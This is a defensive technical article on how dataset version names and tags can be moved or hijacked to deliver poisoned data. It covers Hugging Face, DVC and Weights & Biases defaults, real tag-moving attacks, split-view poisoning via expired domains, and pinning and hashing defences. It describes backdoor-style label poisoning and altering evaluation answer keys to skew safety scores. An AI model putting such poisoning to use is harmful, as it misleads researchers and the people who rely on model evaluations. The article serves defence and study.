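# Dataset version and tag manipulation: how a trusted version name can come to deliver poisoned data, and how to check

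## What a dataset version name points to

Machine-learning researchers often train and test their models on datasets that other people built and published. They download a dataset from a public host and specify which version they want with a version name, such as "v1.0", "main" or "latest". The name itself contains no data, so the host looks it up at download time and delivers whatever state of the dataset it points to then. The people who control the dataset can change what the name points to, and so can anyone who takes over their account. An attacker who does so can put altered data behind a name that others already trust.

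Suppose a training script uses the line `load_dataset("org/dataset")` to load a dataset from the Hugging Face Hub, a site where researchers share models and datasets. A researcher runs the script on Monday, a maintainer replaces one of the dataset's files on Wednesday, and the researcher runs the same script on the same machine on Friday. Because the line doesn't specify a version, the loader uses the state called "main", according to Hugging Face's *Loading methods*. By Friday, "main" includes the replacement file.

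The copy that Monday's run left on the disk does not protect Friday's run. According to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*, the download client reuses a stored file only while the file on the Hub stays the same. If the file has changed and the user wants the latest one, the client downloads the new file and keeps the old one beside it. Friday's run therefore trains on different data from Monday's. This is a silent substitution, in which an unchanged reference delivers different data with no error or notice. The maintainer may have corrected a mistake on Wednesday or deliberately introduced one, and the script runs the same way in both cases.

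### From the name to the bytes

A dataset repository holds the data files, usually a README file that describes them, and a history of earlier states. Repositories on the Hugging Face Hub use Git, a program software developers commonly use to track versions. Hugging Face also offers Storage Buckets, which hold large files without a Git history. Each recorded state of a repository is called a commit, and Git identifies it by a hash, a 40-character string computed from the contents of that state and the history before it.

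Several links lie between a version name and the data. The name leads to a commit, the commit leads to a list of files, and each entry in the list leads to the bytes of one file. The Hub's client lays this chain out on the user's own disk, where anyone can inspect it. In the layout that Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* sets out, every downloaded dataset has a folder with three main parts:

- "refs" contains a small text file for each version name, and the text in it is a single line, the hash of a commit.
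- "snapshots" contains a directory for each downloaded commit, with the familiar file names in it. Each of those names is only a link.
- "blobs" contains the data themselves, and each file there has its own hash as its file name.

To find "train.csv" under the name "main", the client reads the commit hash from the text file "main" in "refs", goes to the directory named after that hash in "snapshots" and follows the link to the file's bytes. If the user supplies a 40-character commit hash instead of a name, the client starts from the commit and skips the lookup in "refs", the step where every problem with version names arises.

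Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* lists the version names of bigcode/the-stack, a large collection of program code for training language models. The branches "main" and "v1.1.a1" point to commits whose hashes begin with 18edc159 and f9826b86, and the tag "v1.0" points to one whose hash begins with c37a8cd1. A branch moves to each new commit that a maintainer adds to it. A maintainer attaches a tag to one commit, typically to mark a release, and by convention leaves it there. The spelling of "v1.1.a1" doesn't show that it is a branch, so a researcher might cite it in a paper as a version number, even though it will point to a different commit after the next upload to it.

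### Which links people can rewrite

Git computes most of the chain. To store a file, it puts a short header giving the object's type and size in front of the contents, then runs both through SHA-1, a function that turns data of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash. In an example from Git's own handbook, a one-line text file containing "version 1" has a hash that begins with 83baae61. Changing one character to make the text "version 2" produces a hash that begins with 1f7a7a47 and has no visible relation to the first.

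Git then hashes the list of files, called a tree, which contains each file's name and hash. Finally, it writes and hashes a commit, which consists of the tree's hash, the preceding commit's hash, the author, the time and a message. Each hash is part of the text that Git hashes next, so a change to any file changes the commit hash, unless someone defeats the hash function. For very large files, the Hub uses an extension called Git LFS, which stores the file elsewhere and puts a short text with its SHA-256 hash in the repository, so the commit hash covers these files too.

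Git makes the first link, from "v1.0" to a commit, by writing 40 characters into a file. Unlike the other links, this one isn't computed, and a person with the right permissions can write 40 different characters. The Git handbook's chapter on references describes a tag as "a reference that never moves", which is a little misleading because this is a convention that Git does not enforce. According to the manual page for `git tag`, the `-f` option replaces an existing tag with another of the same name.

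Developers do take the convention seriously. In *git-pull and tag objects*, a message to Git's mailing list, Torvalds (2007), Git's first author, advised a developer who had tagged the wrong commit to name the corrected version "X.1" rather than reuse "X". Otherwise two people could both have "version X" but hold different files. He called it a big security issue if a tag changes without the knowledge of someone who has already fetched it, and he insisted that Git must not overwrite that person's copy of the tag on the next pull.

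That safeguard helps a person who keeps a Git copy of the repository. According to Hugging Face, the Hub's download client instead creates or updates the matching entry in "refs" with the latest commit hash when a user downloads a file under a branch or tag name. A moved tag should therefore reach Friday's run as easily as an advancing branch does, even on a machine that recorded the old hash on Monday.

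Scientists who share databases met the same problem without Git. In *Reliable Granular References to Changing Linked Data*, Kuhn, Willighagen and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a paper that reports using "DisGeNET-RDF version 4.0", a database of links between genes and diseases. They argued that such a version number cannot guarantee that the provider leaves the version unchanged, so a later reader cannot be sure of retrieving the same data. They proposed an identifier that contains a hash of the data, so that readers can check whether the data has changed instead of trusting the provider.

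### One changed label in a three-file dataset

A toy dataset of film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", illustrates the difference. It has three files: a README, a training file and a test file. On Monday the tag "v1.0" points to the dataset's first commit. On Wednesday the owner changes the label of one review in the training file from "negative" to "positive", commits the change and moves the tag to the new commit. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

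| Item | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | v1.0 | v1.0 |
| Commit hash | a4f9 | 18be |
| Hash of the file list | 7d34 | c852 |
| Hash of README.md | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| Hash of train.csv | 91ab | e07d |
| Hash of test.csv | 2f60 | 2f60 |

A script that requests "v1.0" gets the files described in the first column on Monday and those in the second on Friday. The usual quick checks would miss the change because the dataset's row count and column names stay the same. The file size in bytes is also the same, since "negative" and "positive" have eight letters each. But the hashes of the training file, the file list and the commit all differ.

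The hash of a file is an example of a content hash, a short value of fixed length that someone computes from data and that changes when the data change. Authors can use one as a name. Crall (2024), in *ScatSpotter*, a dataset of photographs for finding dog droppings in parks, identifies the training set of 5,747 images by 1e73d54f, the first eight characters of its content hash, and gives the validation and test sets such identifiers too. A reader who has the images and knows how Crall computed the hash can check whether they are the same ones. (Eight characters are enough to catch an accident, though too few to stop a determined forger.)

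A manifest lists a dataset's files with the content hash of each. The last three rows of the table, for either day, form the manifest of the toy dataset. Git keeps such a list inside every commit, but anyone can make another and store it where the dataset's owner cannot edit it, such as in a paper's appendix.

Pinning a dataset means requesting it by a commit or content hash instead of a version name. In the toy case, the researcher would put the full form of a4f9 into the script. Friday's run would then load Monday's data, or fail if the owner had removed them. A floating reference is any version name, or the absence of one, that can deliver different data at different times. A script can specify a revision and still contain a floating reference, because the loader's `revision` setting accepts a tag, a branch or a commit hash, as Hugging Face's *Load* shows.

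The same commit hash means the same files, but a different one may mean only that someone reworded a commit message or corrected a date, because Git includes those in the calculation. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) compared successive archived states of public software repositories and found 626,008 cases of a moved tag. In about 30 percent of them, the new commit held exactly the same files as the old one. A researcher who finds a new commit behind an old tag should therefore compare the files' content hashes before concluding anything about the data. A different content hash shows that a file has changed, but not whether the change affected one label or ten thousand.

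### Moving an old name and publishing a new version

Altered data can reach a script like the one above by two routes, and they call for different precautions.

In the toy dataset, the owner moved an existing name, so users who requested "v1.0" had reason to expect fixed data but received something else. Rapaport and colleagues found about 10.2 million altered tags in software repositories between 2016 and 2025. About 94 percent of these tags had disappeared. A missing tag makes the download fail, so the user notices. The 626,008 moved tags are a much smaller group but more dangerous, because the name still works, and in 426,595 of those cases the files behind it had changed. Most of the changes were probably ordinary maintenance (the archive cannot show motives), but the data also include a March 2025 attack that pointed 346 tags in one repository to the same malicious commit. These figures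 cover only program code. The Hub's dataset repositories use the same kind of tag, so their tags can be moved in the same way, though the frequencies may differ.

The Monday and Friday script followed the other route. The maintainer published a new version, and the "main" branch advanced to it, as branches are meant to. Many projects also offer an alias, usually "latest", which is a version name that the publisher intends to redirect from time to time so that users receive updates without editing their code. An attacker who gains the right to publish does not need to tamper with an old release, because they can add a new version and the alias will, by design, deliver it to everyone who uses that name.

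The same label can serve as a fixed release for one person and as a movable alias for another. Rapaport and colleagues describe an example from GitHub, a large code-hosting site. Some of GitHub's guidance encourages developers of reusable build steps to move their major-version tags as they publish new releases, while its security guidance tells users of those build steps to pin them to commit hashes. A user who sees only the tag cannot tell whether its owner keeps it fixed or moves it.

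If a tag such as "v1.0" points to a different commit than it did last month, something unusual has happened, and a defender can detect it by comparing the commit's hash with a recorded one. Branches such as "main" routinely move to new commits, so a defender has to examine the new data to tell a correction from an attack. A host could prevent tags from being moved by forbidding changes to them after publication, but an attacker could still add poisoned data to a branch. Pinning the dataset to a commit hash protects against both until the researcher decides to update.

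### Why someone would alter a dataset

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of data to change what a model learns from it or how the model scores on it. A poisoned version is a dataset version altered for that purpose. An attacker who poisons a training set may want to make the model worse in general or change its behavior only on certain inputs. For example, if an invented phrase always appears with the label "positive" in the film-review data, a model trained on that data may come to rate any text containing the phrase as positive. It may behave normally on everything else, so ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. Shared datasets are attractive targets because an attacker can edit the data once and affect the models that many users train on it.

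Evaluation sets, the data on which researchers measure a finished model, are also a target because altering them changes a model's score without changing the model. This can mislead people about which of two models is better, or whether a model is safe enough to release. Such sets are often small, so each record carries more weight. In a test of 500 questions, an attacker who replaces ten correct answers in the key with wrong ones can lower a good model's score by two percentage points. If the attacker picks wrong answers that a favoured model is known to give, that model's score rises by the same amount. Even a well-meant correction does damage if it goes unnoticed. If a team tests one model before the correction and its rival after it, the two models have taken different tests under the same name, and the team may publish the difference in scores as a difference between the models.

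## Finding the references in a pipeline that can change

Before a team can pin its datasets, it needs to know which ones its project loads and how the project requests each one. The main training script rarely contains every request. Others are in notebooks, configuration files, shell commands and third-party libraries that fetch data on their own.

For each reference, the team should record where it occurs, the exact request, the tool that carries out the request, and whether the reference is floating or pinned. The tool matters because the same label can behave differently between tools. For example, "v2" in a Git repository may be a tag that a maintainer can move, but in Weights & Biases, a service that tracks machine-learning experiments and their data, it is a number that stays with one version of a dataset.

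### Searching the code

A text search for the usual download calls is a good start. The following command prints every matching line in a project with its file name and line number:

```
grep -rnE --exclude-dir=.git "load_dataset|get_dataset_|hf_dataset|hf_hub_download|snapshot_download|use_artifact|artifact get|tfds\.load|dataset_download|dvc (get|import)|https?://" .
```

The results will include many harmless links in comments, which a person has to sort out by hand. They will also include calls that only look up information about a dataset, and these need checking too. For example, a script may call `get_dataset_split_names` to list a dataset's parts, such as "train" and "test", and then load each one. According to Hugging Face, this lookup uses "main" unless the user specifies a revision. If the script specifies a commit hash only in the loading call, the list of parts can still change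 when someone edits "main".

Bandit, a free program that scans Python code for security problems, has automated this search since version 1.8.6. The check, described in Bandit's *B615*, reports calls that download models, tokenizers, files or datasets from the Hugging Face Hub without a commit hash. It reports `load_dataset("org/dataset-name")` both on its own and with `revision="main"`, `revision="v1.0"` or `revision="refs/pr/1"`, the last of which names a proposed change to a repository.

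Developers may be surprised when Bandit warns about "v1.0.0", since they did specify a version. Bandit warns because the tag may later point to other files. The check examines only the text of the revision, not the repository's history, so it treats a tag that nobody has ever moved like any other. That is the right policy for a defender, because someone could still move the tag later.

### How many projects would fail the check

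Hinds and Kammel, the two security researchers who developed the check, also audited public code in *Silent Injection*. They started from the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that use Hugging Face's Transformers library, a common tool for loading language models. They then used an automated scan to search these repositories for downloads without a commit hash. The scan classed 1,618 repositories as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and 2 as safe. It found 15,320 vulnerable files, or about nine per repository.

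The headline figure, that 99 percent of the repositories are misconfigured, probably includes the 48 that are partly safe. The 1,618 unsafe ones alone make up 97 percent, and adding the 48 brings the share to 99.9 percent.

The audit does not show how many projects load *datasets* without a pin. Hinds and Kammel counted datasets together with models, tokenizers (which split text into units that a model can process) and single files, so a repository could fail because of one unpinned tokenizer in an example script. Private pipelines may also differ from popular public ones, and a floating reference makes an attack possible but does not show that one took place. Still, only 2 of 1,668 repositories passed. A reader judging someone else's pipeline should assume that its dataset references float until they see a commit hash.

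### What a code scan misses

Many projects keep the name of a dataset in a configuration file so researchers can change it without editing the code. The code contains a call such as `load_dataset(cfg.name, revision=cfg.revision)`. A scan of the Python code finds the call but not the value of `cfg.revision`, which may be a commit hash in one experiment's file and "main" in another's. Someone has to open every configuration file the project uses and classify each entry separately.

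Libraries that load datasets for the user are easier to overlook. One example from AI safety is Inspect, a framework for testing language models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An evaluation written in Inspect can load its test questions with `hf_dataset("org/dataset", split="test")`. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.dataset*, this function has a `revision` option that accepts a branch name or a commit hash and defaults to `None`. Unless the evaluation's author sets this option, the version of the dataset it loads can change.

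The calls listed in B615 do not include `hf_dataset`, so Bandit would probably not warn about it. The search command above does include it, but finds it only if the evaluation's code is part of the project. Researchers often install evaluations as packages instead, which puts the call in a folder that neither search covers by default. A team that reports safety scores should also run both searches on the source code of its evaluation packages.

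Raw web links can also leave a dataset unpinned. Inspect's `csv_dataset` function can read a table of questions directly from an HTTPS address, and it has no revision option. Whoever controls the file at that address can replace it at any time. Some links do contain a version. For instance, links to files on the Hugging Face Hub usually have "main" in the middle of the path, and a link with a full commit hash there instead is pinned.

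A few other requests look like ordinary dataset names but are not:

- The Hugging Face loader accepts paths that begin with "buckets/". They lead to Storage Buckets, where there is no commit to pin.
- The loader also accepts a folder on the user's own disk. If a folder called "org/dataset" exists where the script runs, the same text can refer to it instead of the Hub. Hugging Face advises users to add the prefix "hf://" if they want to allow only the remote dataset, or to write an absolute path if they want only the local one.
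- A dataset may come from a project that got it from somewhere else. DVC, a tool for tracking data alongside code in Git, supports such chains. In an example in DVC's *import*, project C imports a folder from project B, and one file in that folder comes from project A. The record in project C mentions only B, so a person who wants to know who supplied the data has to look at B's records too.

### What each tool delivers by default

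Once the list is complete, someone has to work out what each request would deliver. That depends on the tool's rules, especially what it does when the user gives no version.

Code copied from official documentation often contains references that can change. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* illustrates the revision option with `revision="main"`, which has the same effect as leaving the option out. Weights & Biases' *Download and use artifacts* shows users how to request "bike-dataset:latest".

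Weights & Biases calls a stored dataset or model an artifact. When a user first saves one, the service names it "v0". According to Weights & Biases' *Create an artifact alias*, the service compares checksums at the next save and creates "v1" if the contents have changed. It also attaches the alias "latest" to each newly saved version by default. Users can add other aliases, such as "production", and later move them to other versions. Weights & Biases' *wandb artifact get* explains that the command-line tool downloads "latest" if the user doesn't specify a version.

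The version number is much safer than the alias. Weights & Biases' *Artifact* states that nobody can change a version's manifest after saving it. A request for "v2" contains no hash, so it is not strictly a pin, and the user has to trust the service to enforce its own rule. Artifacts that hold only links to files stored elsewhere are an exception. The service normally records a checksum for each linked file, but the user can turn this off, and for link types it does not recognise, the service hashes only the address. In either case, "v2" always contains the same links, but the files behind them may change.

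DVC has two download commands, but only `dvc import` records which version it downloaded. `dvc get` downloads the data from the latest commit of the default branch unless the user specifies another. `dvc import` uses the same default, but it also writes a small text file containing a hash of the data and, in a field called `rev_lock`, the commit hash. An import without a specified version therefore uses the latest commit at the time the user runs it, and stays at that commit until somebody runs `dvc update`, the only command that can change it, according to DVC's *update*.

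When a DVC user imports data by tag, DVC records the tag's name in a `rev` field and the commit hash in a `rev_lock` field. The project uses the data at that hash until someone runs `dvc update`, which looks up the tag again and fetches the new data if the tag has been moved. A plain `dvc update` does not change an import made by commit hash.

| Tool | What a request without a version delivers | What counts as a fixed request | What looks fixed but can change |
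|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face datasets | The current state of "main" | `revision` with a full commit hash | `revision` with a tag such as "v1.0" |
| Weights & Biases artifacts | The version with the alias "latest" (on the command line) | A version number such as ":v2" | An alias such as ":production" |
| DVC, `dvc get` | The latest commit of the default branch | `--rev` with a commit hash | `--rev` with a tag |
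| DVC, `dvc import` | The latest commit of the default branch, which DVC then records | The recorded `rev_lock`, until the next update | `--rev` with a tag, at the next update |
| TensorFlow Datasets | The newest version that the installed package offers | A full version number, such as "mnist:3.0.1" | The name alone, after a package upgrade |
| Kaggle | The newest version | A path that ends in a version number, such as "/versions/2" | The dataset's name alone |
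| Zenodo | The newest version, through the DOI for all versions | The DOI of a single version | The DOI for all versions |

The entries for TensorFlow Datasets, Kaggle and Zenodo describe how these services have worked for some years, and readers should confirm them in the current documentation before relying on them. Zenodo, a public archive for research data, needs particular care. It gives each version of a dataset its own DOI, a lasting identifier for a publication or dataset, and gives the dataset as a whole another DOI that leads to the newest version. The two kinds of DOI look alike, so a paper can cite a valid DOI that leads readers to data its authors never used.

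A user can check a commit hash against the data, but version numbers from Weights & Biases, TensorFlow Datasets, Kaggle and Zenodo are reliable only if the provider keeps to its rules. It makes sense to mark these version numbers as "fixed by the provider" in the list and return to them later if the dataset is important.

The Hugging Face loader also runs some basic checks after a download, but they don't pin a floating reference. In one report on the issue tracker of Hugging Face's datasets library, a user who loaded only some of a dataset's files got an error because the sizes did not match those in the dataset's README. This kind of check catches an incomplete download, but it would not stop an attacker with write access, who could edit the README together with the data, or change a label without changing any sizes.

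### An example of a finished list

The list for a small invented project might look like this:

| Place | Request | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| train.py | `load_dataset("org/reviews")` | Floating | No revision, so the loader uses "main" |
| train.py | `load_dataset("org/extra", revision="v1.0")` | Floating | The owner can move the tag |
| config.yaml | "org/news" with a 40-character revision | Pinned | The revision is a commit hash |
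| eval.py | `hf_dataset("org/safety", split="test")` | Floating | Inspect's default revision is `None` |
| eval.py | `csv_dataset` with a web link | Floating | The function has no revision option |
| images.dvc | Tag "cats-v1" with a `rev_lock` | Pinned for now | The next `dvc update` follows the tag |
| run.sh | `wandb artifact get team/project/set:v2` | Fixed by the provider | Nobody can change a saved version's manifest |

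Four of the seven references are floating. Bandit's documented patterns cover only the two in train.py and miss the other two, which both supply test questions. If the team had relied on the scan alone, it could have pinned its training data and still tested its models on questions that someone else can change.

### What a local copy can hide

A cache stores earlier downloads on the user's machine. It saves time, but it can hide a change to a dataset from the user, or delay the change's effect until the user moves to another machine.

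In the first example, Friday's run downloaded the new file even though an older copy was on the disk, but users have reported exceptions. In *How exactly does datasets versioning work?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a dataset's creator uploaded new files, ran the library's test command and found that it had used the old files from the cache. The person who replied suspected a bug in the test command.

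According to UK AISI, Inspect's `hf_dataset` reads a dataset from the Hub once and, by design, reuses the stored copy in later runs unless the user sets `cached=False` or specifies a revision. Suppose a researcher first runs a safety evaluation in March, and the dataset's owner replaces twenty of its questions in May. A colleague who installs the same evaluation in June gets the new questions, while the researcher still uses the old ones. Their scores are not comparable, even though they run identical code and neither sees an error.

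If the user specifies a revision, Inspect ignores the `cached` option and checks the dataset against the Hub before loading it. This is harmless with a commit hash, but with `revision="main"` the next run will pick up any change. A researcher who adds "main" to be careful is therefore exposed to a bad upload sooner than one who omits the revision and already has a stored copy.

Caching can also cause a loader to ignore a proper pin. On January 2, 2026, a user reported in issue 7928 of Hugging Face's datasets library that `load_dataset` ignores the `revision` option when it cannot find the dataset on the Hub and has any version of it in the cache. Pull request 8156, a fix proposed on April 26, 2026, describes the same fault on machines that are offline or cannot reach the Hub. According to its description, in a copy of the issue tracker hosted by Hugging Face, the loader returns the most recently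 modified version in the cache.

In the toy dataset of film reviews, a researcher who ran the script on both days would have Monday's commit a4f9 and Friday's commit 18be in her cache. If she then pins a4f9 and starts a training run on a machine without internet access, which is common in research computing centres, the loader may give her 18be, the version she was trying to avoid. Evaluations in Inspect may have the same problem, because `hf_dataset` relies on the same library.

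The issue that the pull request was meant to close was still open in a copy of the tracker with entries up to July 8, 2026, so the maintainers had probably not accepted the fix by then. Another pull request, 7929, deals only with revisions that don't exist, according to a comment on the issue. Anyone who works offline should check the current status of 8156. Until their installed version includes a fix, they should verify the hashes of the files they receive as well as requesting the right commit.

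One commenter on the issue thought it was more of a feature request than a bug, because the loader logs a clear message when it falls back on the cache. But users may not see that message. A reply in another forum thread, *Load_dataset() doesn't load ONE of the Subset*, gives its level as "info", which users normally see only after they turn on more detailed logging. The level may have changed since then, but even so, a single line is easy to miss in the log of a long training run.

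Weights & Biases has a different problem with leftover files. The company says its `download` method does not modify files already in the target folder. If the publisher removed a mislabeled file from "v2", a user who downloads "v2" into the folder that holds "v1" will still have that file, and a training script that reads everything in the folder will use it. Users can avoid this by deleting the folder first or by using the `checkout` method, which removes any files that do not belong to the requested version.

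A team should run its whole pipeline once on a clean machine, with internet access and empty caches, and log every download. The log will show requests that the text search missed, including those from installed packages. For datasets from the Hugging Face Hub, the team can also check the "refs" folders that the download client creates. A file called "main" or "v1.0" in such a folder means that some part of the pipeline requested the dataset by that name, even if nobody found the line of code. An empty "refs" folder is weaker evidence that no such request was made, since a script that downloads a file through a raw web link bypasses the client and leaves no trace there.

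## How version names have been moved, and who can move them

A floating reference does no harm until someone changes what it delivers. To judge the risk, a team has to work out who could make that change. For a dataset on a public host, there are four main possibilities:

- The maintainer can move a tag or add to a branch. So can anyone else with write access to the repository, including automated accounts that upload new data.
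- Someone who steals a write token can do whatever its owner could. A token is a string that a program sends to the host instead of a password. People often store tokens in scripts and build systems, where others may find them.
- Someone who registers an abandoned name, such as that of a deleted account or an expired web domain, can publish new data at an address that old scripts still use.
- An intruder in the hosting platform may be able to alter datasets without going through any maintainer's account.

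Most documented cases of moved version names come from software repositories, while the best work on datasets concerns expired web domains.

### How often people move tags

Rapaport and colleagues found the altered tags by comparing successive records in Software Heritage, an archive that visits public code repositories repeatedly. A repository no longer shows where a moved tag used to point. Of the 328.4 million repositories the archive had visited at least twice, 45.5 million met their criteria and had at least one tag. They left out everything before February 23, 2016, because a fault in the archive had produced about five million false alterations.

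Of the 10,171,046 alterations they found, 626,008 were moves, which break down as follows:

| What changed when the tag moved | Moves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The files | 426,595 | 68% |
| Only details of the commit, such as its date or message | 188,974 | 30% |
| Only the tag itself, for example its format | 10,439 | 2% |

Of the moves in the first row, 78 percent modified at least one existing file and 51 percent added one.

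The alterations came from 188,713 repositories, or 0.41 percent of those with tags, so most owners seem to leave their tags unchanged. The affected repositories had an average of 53.9 alterations each, but the median was 3, because a few projects deleted tags in bulk. For example, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, removed tens of thousands of tags from one repository because of performance problems with Git. That repository and 28 copies of it account for 742,919 deletions.

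Rapaport and colleagues found at least one alteration in about 0.02 percent of GitHub repositories with no more than one star (a user's mark of approval) and in 0.75 percent of those with more than 500. Part of this gap probably comes from the method, since the archive visits popular repositories more often and popular repositories are more likely to have tags. Still, these figures are no reason to trust a tag just because many people use it.

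The 0.41 percent figure covers program code over almost ten years and includes deletions, so it is not the chance that a given dataset's tag will move. It is also a lower bound, because the archive misses any tag that someone moves and then moves back between two visits.

### Software builds that failed

Rapaport and colleagues also checked whether these alterations had affected anyone, using Nixpkgs, a large collection of instructions for building software packages on Linux. Many of them request source code by tag but also contain a hash of the code the packager originally received.

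The researchers found 2,407 packages whose source code came from a repository with at least one altered tag. Only 32 of the altered tags appeared in the packages' own instructions. When the researchers turned off Nix's cache of old source code, 7 packages failed to build, four because the tag no longer existed and three because the files behind the tag did not match the stored hash. The other 25 packages matched, most likely because their packagers wrote the instructions after the tag changed.

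Seven failures is a small number, but the three mismatches are the kind of silent substitution that a dataset user should worry about. Nix detected them only because it had a hash to compare with. A training script that requests a dataset by tag usually has no hash, so it would have loaded the new files without an error.

Maintainers can change what a version name points to without meaning any harm. In 2025, the maintainers of go-containerregistry, a library for the Go programming language, deleted the tag v0.20.4 and recreated it with additional commits. Go's tools compare checksums, so users got an error. The project had to publish v0.20.5 and warn people that v0.20.4 was unusable as a Go module.

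### Attacks that moved many tags at once

tj-actions/changed-files is a ready-made build step that many developers use in their projects on GitHub. On March 14, 2025, attackers moved its version tags to a commit with malicious code. The 346 moved tags mentioned earlier were in a copy of this repository called zendesk/changed-files. The next time a project ran the build step, the code copied the build machine's memory into the log, along with any passwords and tokens it contained.

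Developers who had chosen a specific older release, such as v39, were no safer than those who followed the newest one. In the copy, 340 of the 346 tags had stayed in place for at least 148 days before the attack. A cautious developer might well have picked one because it had worked for months without trouble. A dataset user who prefers "v1.0" to "main" for the same reason takes the same risk.

A year later, attackers did something similar to Trivy, a free security scanner from Aqua Security, after stealing a privileged access token. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), they extracted the token in late February by exploiting a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. On March 19 the attackers used their remaining access to move almost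 every version tag of trivy-action, the build step that runs the scanner, and all seven tags of a related repository.

Aqua Security reports in its timeline that the attackers moved 76 of trivy-action's 77 tags, but it gives the number as 75 in a more technical passage that seems to draw on outside researchers' work. The difference hardly matters to users, who had to assume that any tag might be malicious.

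The attackers also made the new commits look old. Each one had the same author, dates and message as the commit it replaced, so a person who looked up the tag in the project's history would have seen a familiar entry. The commit hash was different, though. Aqua Security lists several other signs of forgery:

- GitHub had signed the original commits when developers merged them through its website, but the forged ones had no signature.
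- A forged commit might have a date in 2021 or 2022, although the commit before it dated from March 2026.
- Each forged commit changed a single file, whereas the originals had changed several.

All of these can help an investigator who already suspects a problem. For routine checks, comparing the commit hash with one recorded earlier is much easier, and it works even when the details have been copied.

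The altered build step ran the malicious code first and then the real scan, so users got the output they expected and had little reason to investigate. The Trivy team says it contained the attack after about three hours, but Aqua Security tells users to treat anything that ran trivy-action during a roughly twelve-hour period as potentially compromised. On March 22, the attackers regained access and published two more malicious images of the scanner.

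The attack left one trivy-action tag, 0.35.0, unchanged. Aqua Security says in one place that the tag was protected by GitHub's immutable releases, a feature that stops people from moving a release's tag. Elsewhere it says that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their forgeries, and that changing the latest release might have drawn attention. Both explanations may be partly true, so for now the unchanged tag is poor evidence that immutable releases stopped the attackers from moving it.

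A dataset may still be at risk after its maintainer announces that the team has replaced a stolen token. Trivy's clean-up was incomplete, and the attackers moved the tags 18 days after the project made such an announcement. A team that depends on a dataset with a stolen token should compare its hashes on the day of the notice and again some weeks later.

### Abandoned names and split-view poisoning

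An owner can also lose control of a name by giving it up. If a host lets new users take the names of deleted accounts, a stranger can register the deleted account name "org" and upload a dataset called "dataset". An old script that requests "org/dataset" would then load the stranger's data. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks described this risk for models on the Hugging Face Hub.

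For datasets, the closest demonstration concerns web domains. The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only an index, a list of web addresses with a caption for each, and users download the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. The owner of each website can change what its addresses deliver without any change to the index.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) called the resulting attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user see different content at the same address. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, so an attacker can buy an expired one and put new images at the old addresses without breaking into anything.

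The researchers studied ten such datasets and found that an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in any of them this way for 60 dollars a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Earlier research had found this share large enough for some kinds of poisoning. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had expired. In LAION-400M, from 2021, 0.71 percent of images were on expired domains, compared with 6.48 percent in PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010.

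A new dataset can have the same problem on the day it appears. Carlini and colleagues examined COYO-700M, another list of images, on its release date in August 2022. They found that an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought domains hosting 0.1 percent of its images. The maintainers had taken almost a year to collect the list, and some domains had expired in the meantime.

To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each one and logged the incoming requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They did not poison any, and their servers answered every image request with "not found".

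Pinning a dataset to a commit hash protects a user against a moved tag but not against split-view poisoning. The index doesn't change in this attack, so a user can pin it and still download poisoned images. A team that finds a commit hash in its code should therefore check whether the dataset at that commit contains the data or only links to it.

### Hashes for linked files

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers add a SHA-256 hash of each image to the index. The download tool computes the hash of every image it receives and discards any image whose hash doesn't match. As long as the index is genuine, an attacker can't get a substitute image past this check.

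After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, began providing such hashes. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests that reached their domains, but users have to turn it on. Published hashes don't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them.

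The defence also discards images that changed for harmless reasons. A website may compress its pictures again or replace them with larger versions, and either change produces a new hash. The researchers compared the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, as downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses delivered in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them were identical to the originals. A user who insisted on matching hashes would have lost two thirds of the dataset. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that in some datasets about half of the images no longer match after a year.

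Some datasets, such as COYO-700M, instead use perceptual hashes, which stay roughly the same when an image changes only slightly. Checking against these hashes keeps more of the images and is useful for finding accidental changes. But Carlini and colleagues warn that an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass the check, so it offers little protection against deliberate poisoning.

Six datasets have adopted the defence since 2023, but MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC, which appeared after the first version of the paper, did not. When the researchers revised the paper, they found no content hashes in these three datasets' lists of images. Between 0.09 and 0.24 percent of the images in each dataset were on expired domains. These shares are smaller than in the older datasets, but they will probably grow as more domains expire.

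Nobody seemed to have exploited this weakness by the time of the study. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owners and images. They found one in Conceptual Captions 3M, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, although they could inspect only a sample of the many domains whose images had changed.

### Poison that arrives before the version is fixed

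An attacker can also act before the maintainer records a version. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning and studied it on Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month. Volunteers usually remove vandalism from the live site, often within minutes. But if Wikipedia copies an article before they remove the vandalism, it stays in that copy permanently.

The researchers showed that outsiders can predict fairly accurately when the snapshot process will reach a given Wikipedia article. They cautiously estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia articles, although they expected bans and limits on editing to lower the real figure. They made no edits to test this.

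Here, a content hash would preserve the poison, since every user would receive the same bad copy and every check would succeed. A delay before publication does help. The researchers suggested that Wikipedia hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make during that time. They estimated that this would catch about 90 percent of the vandalism, compared with 50 percent after five minutes.

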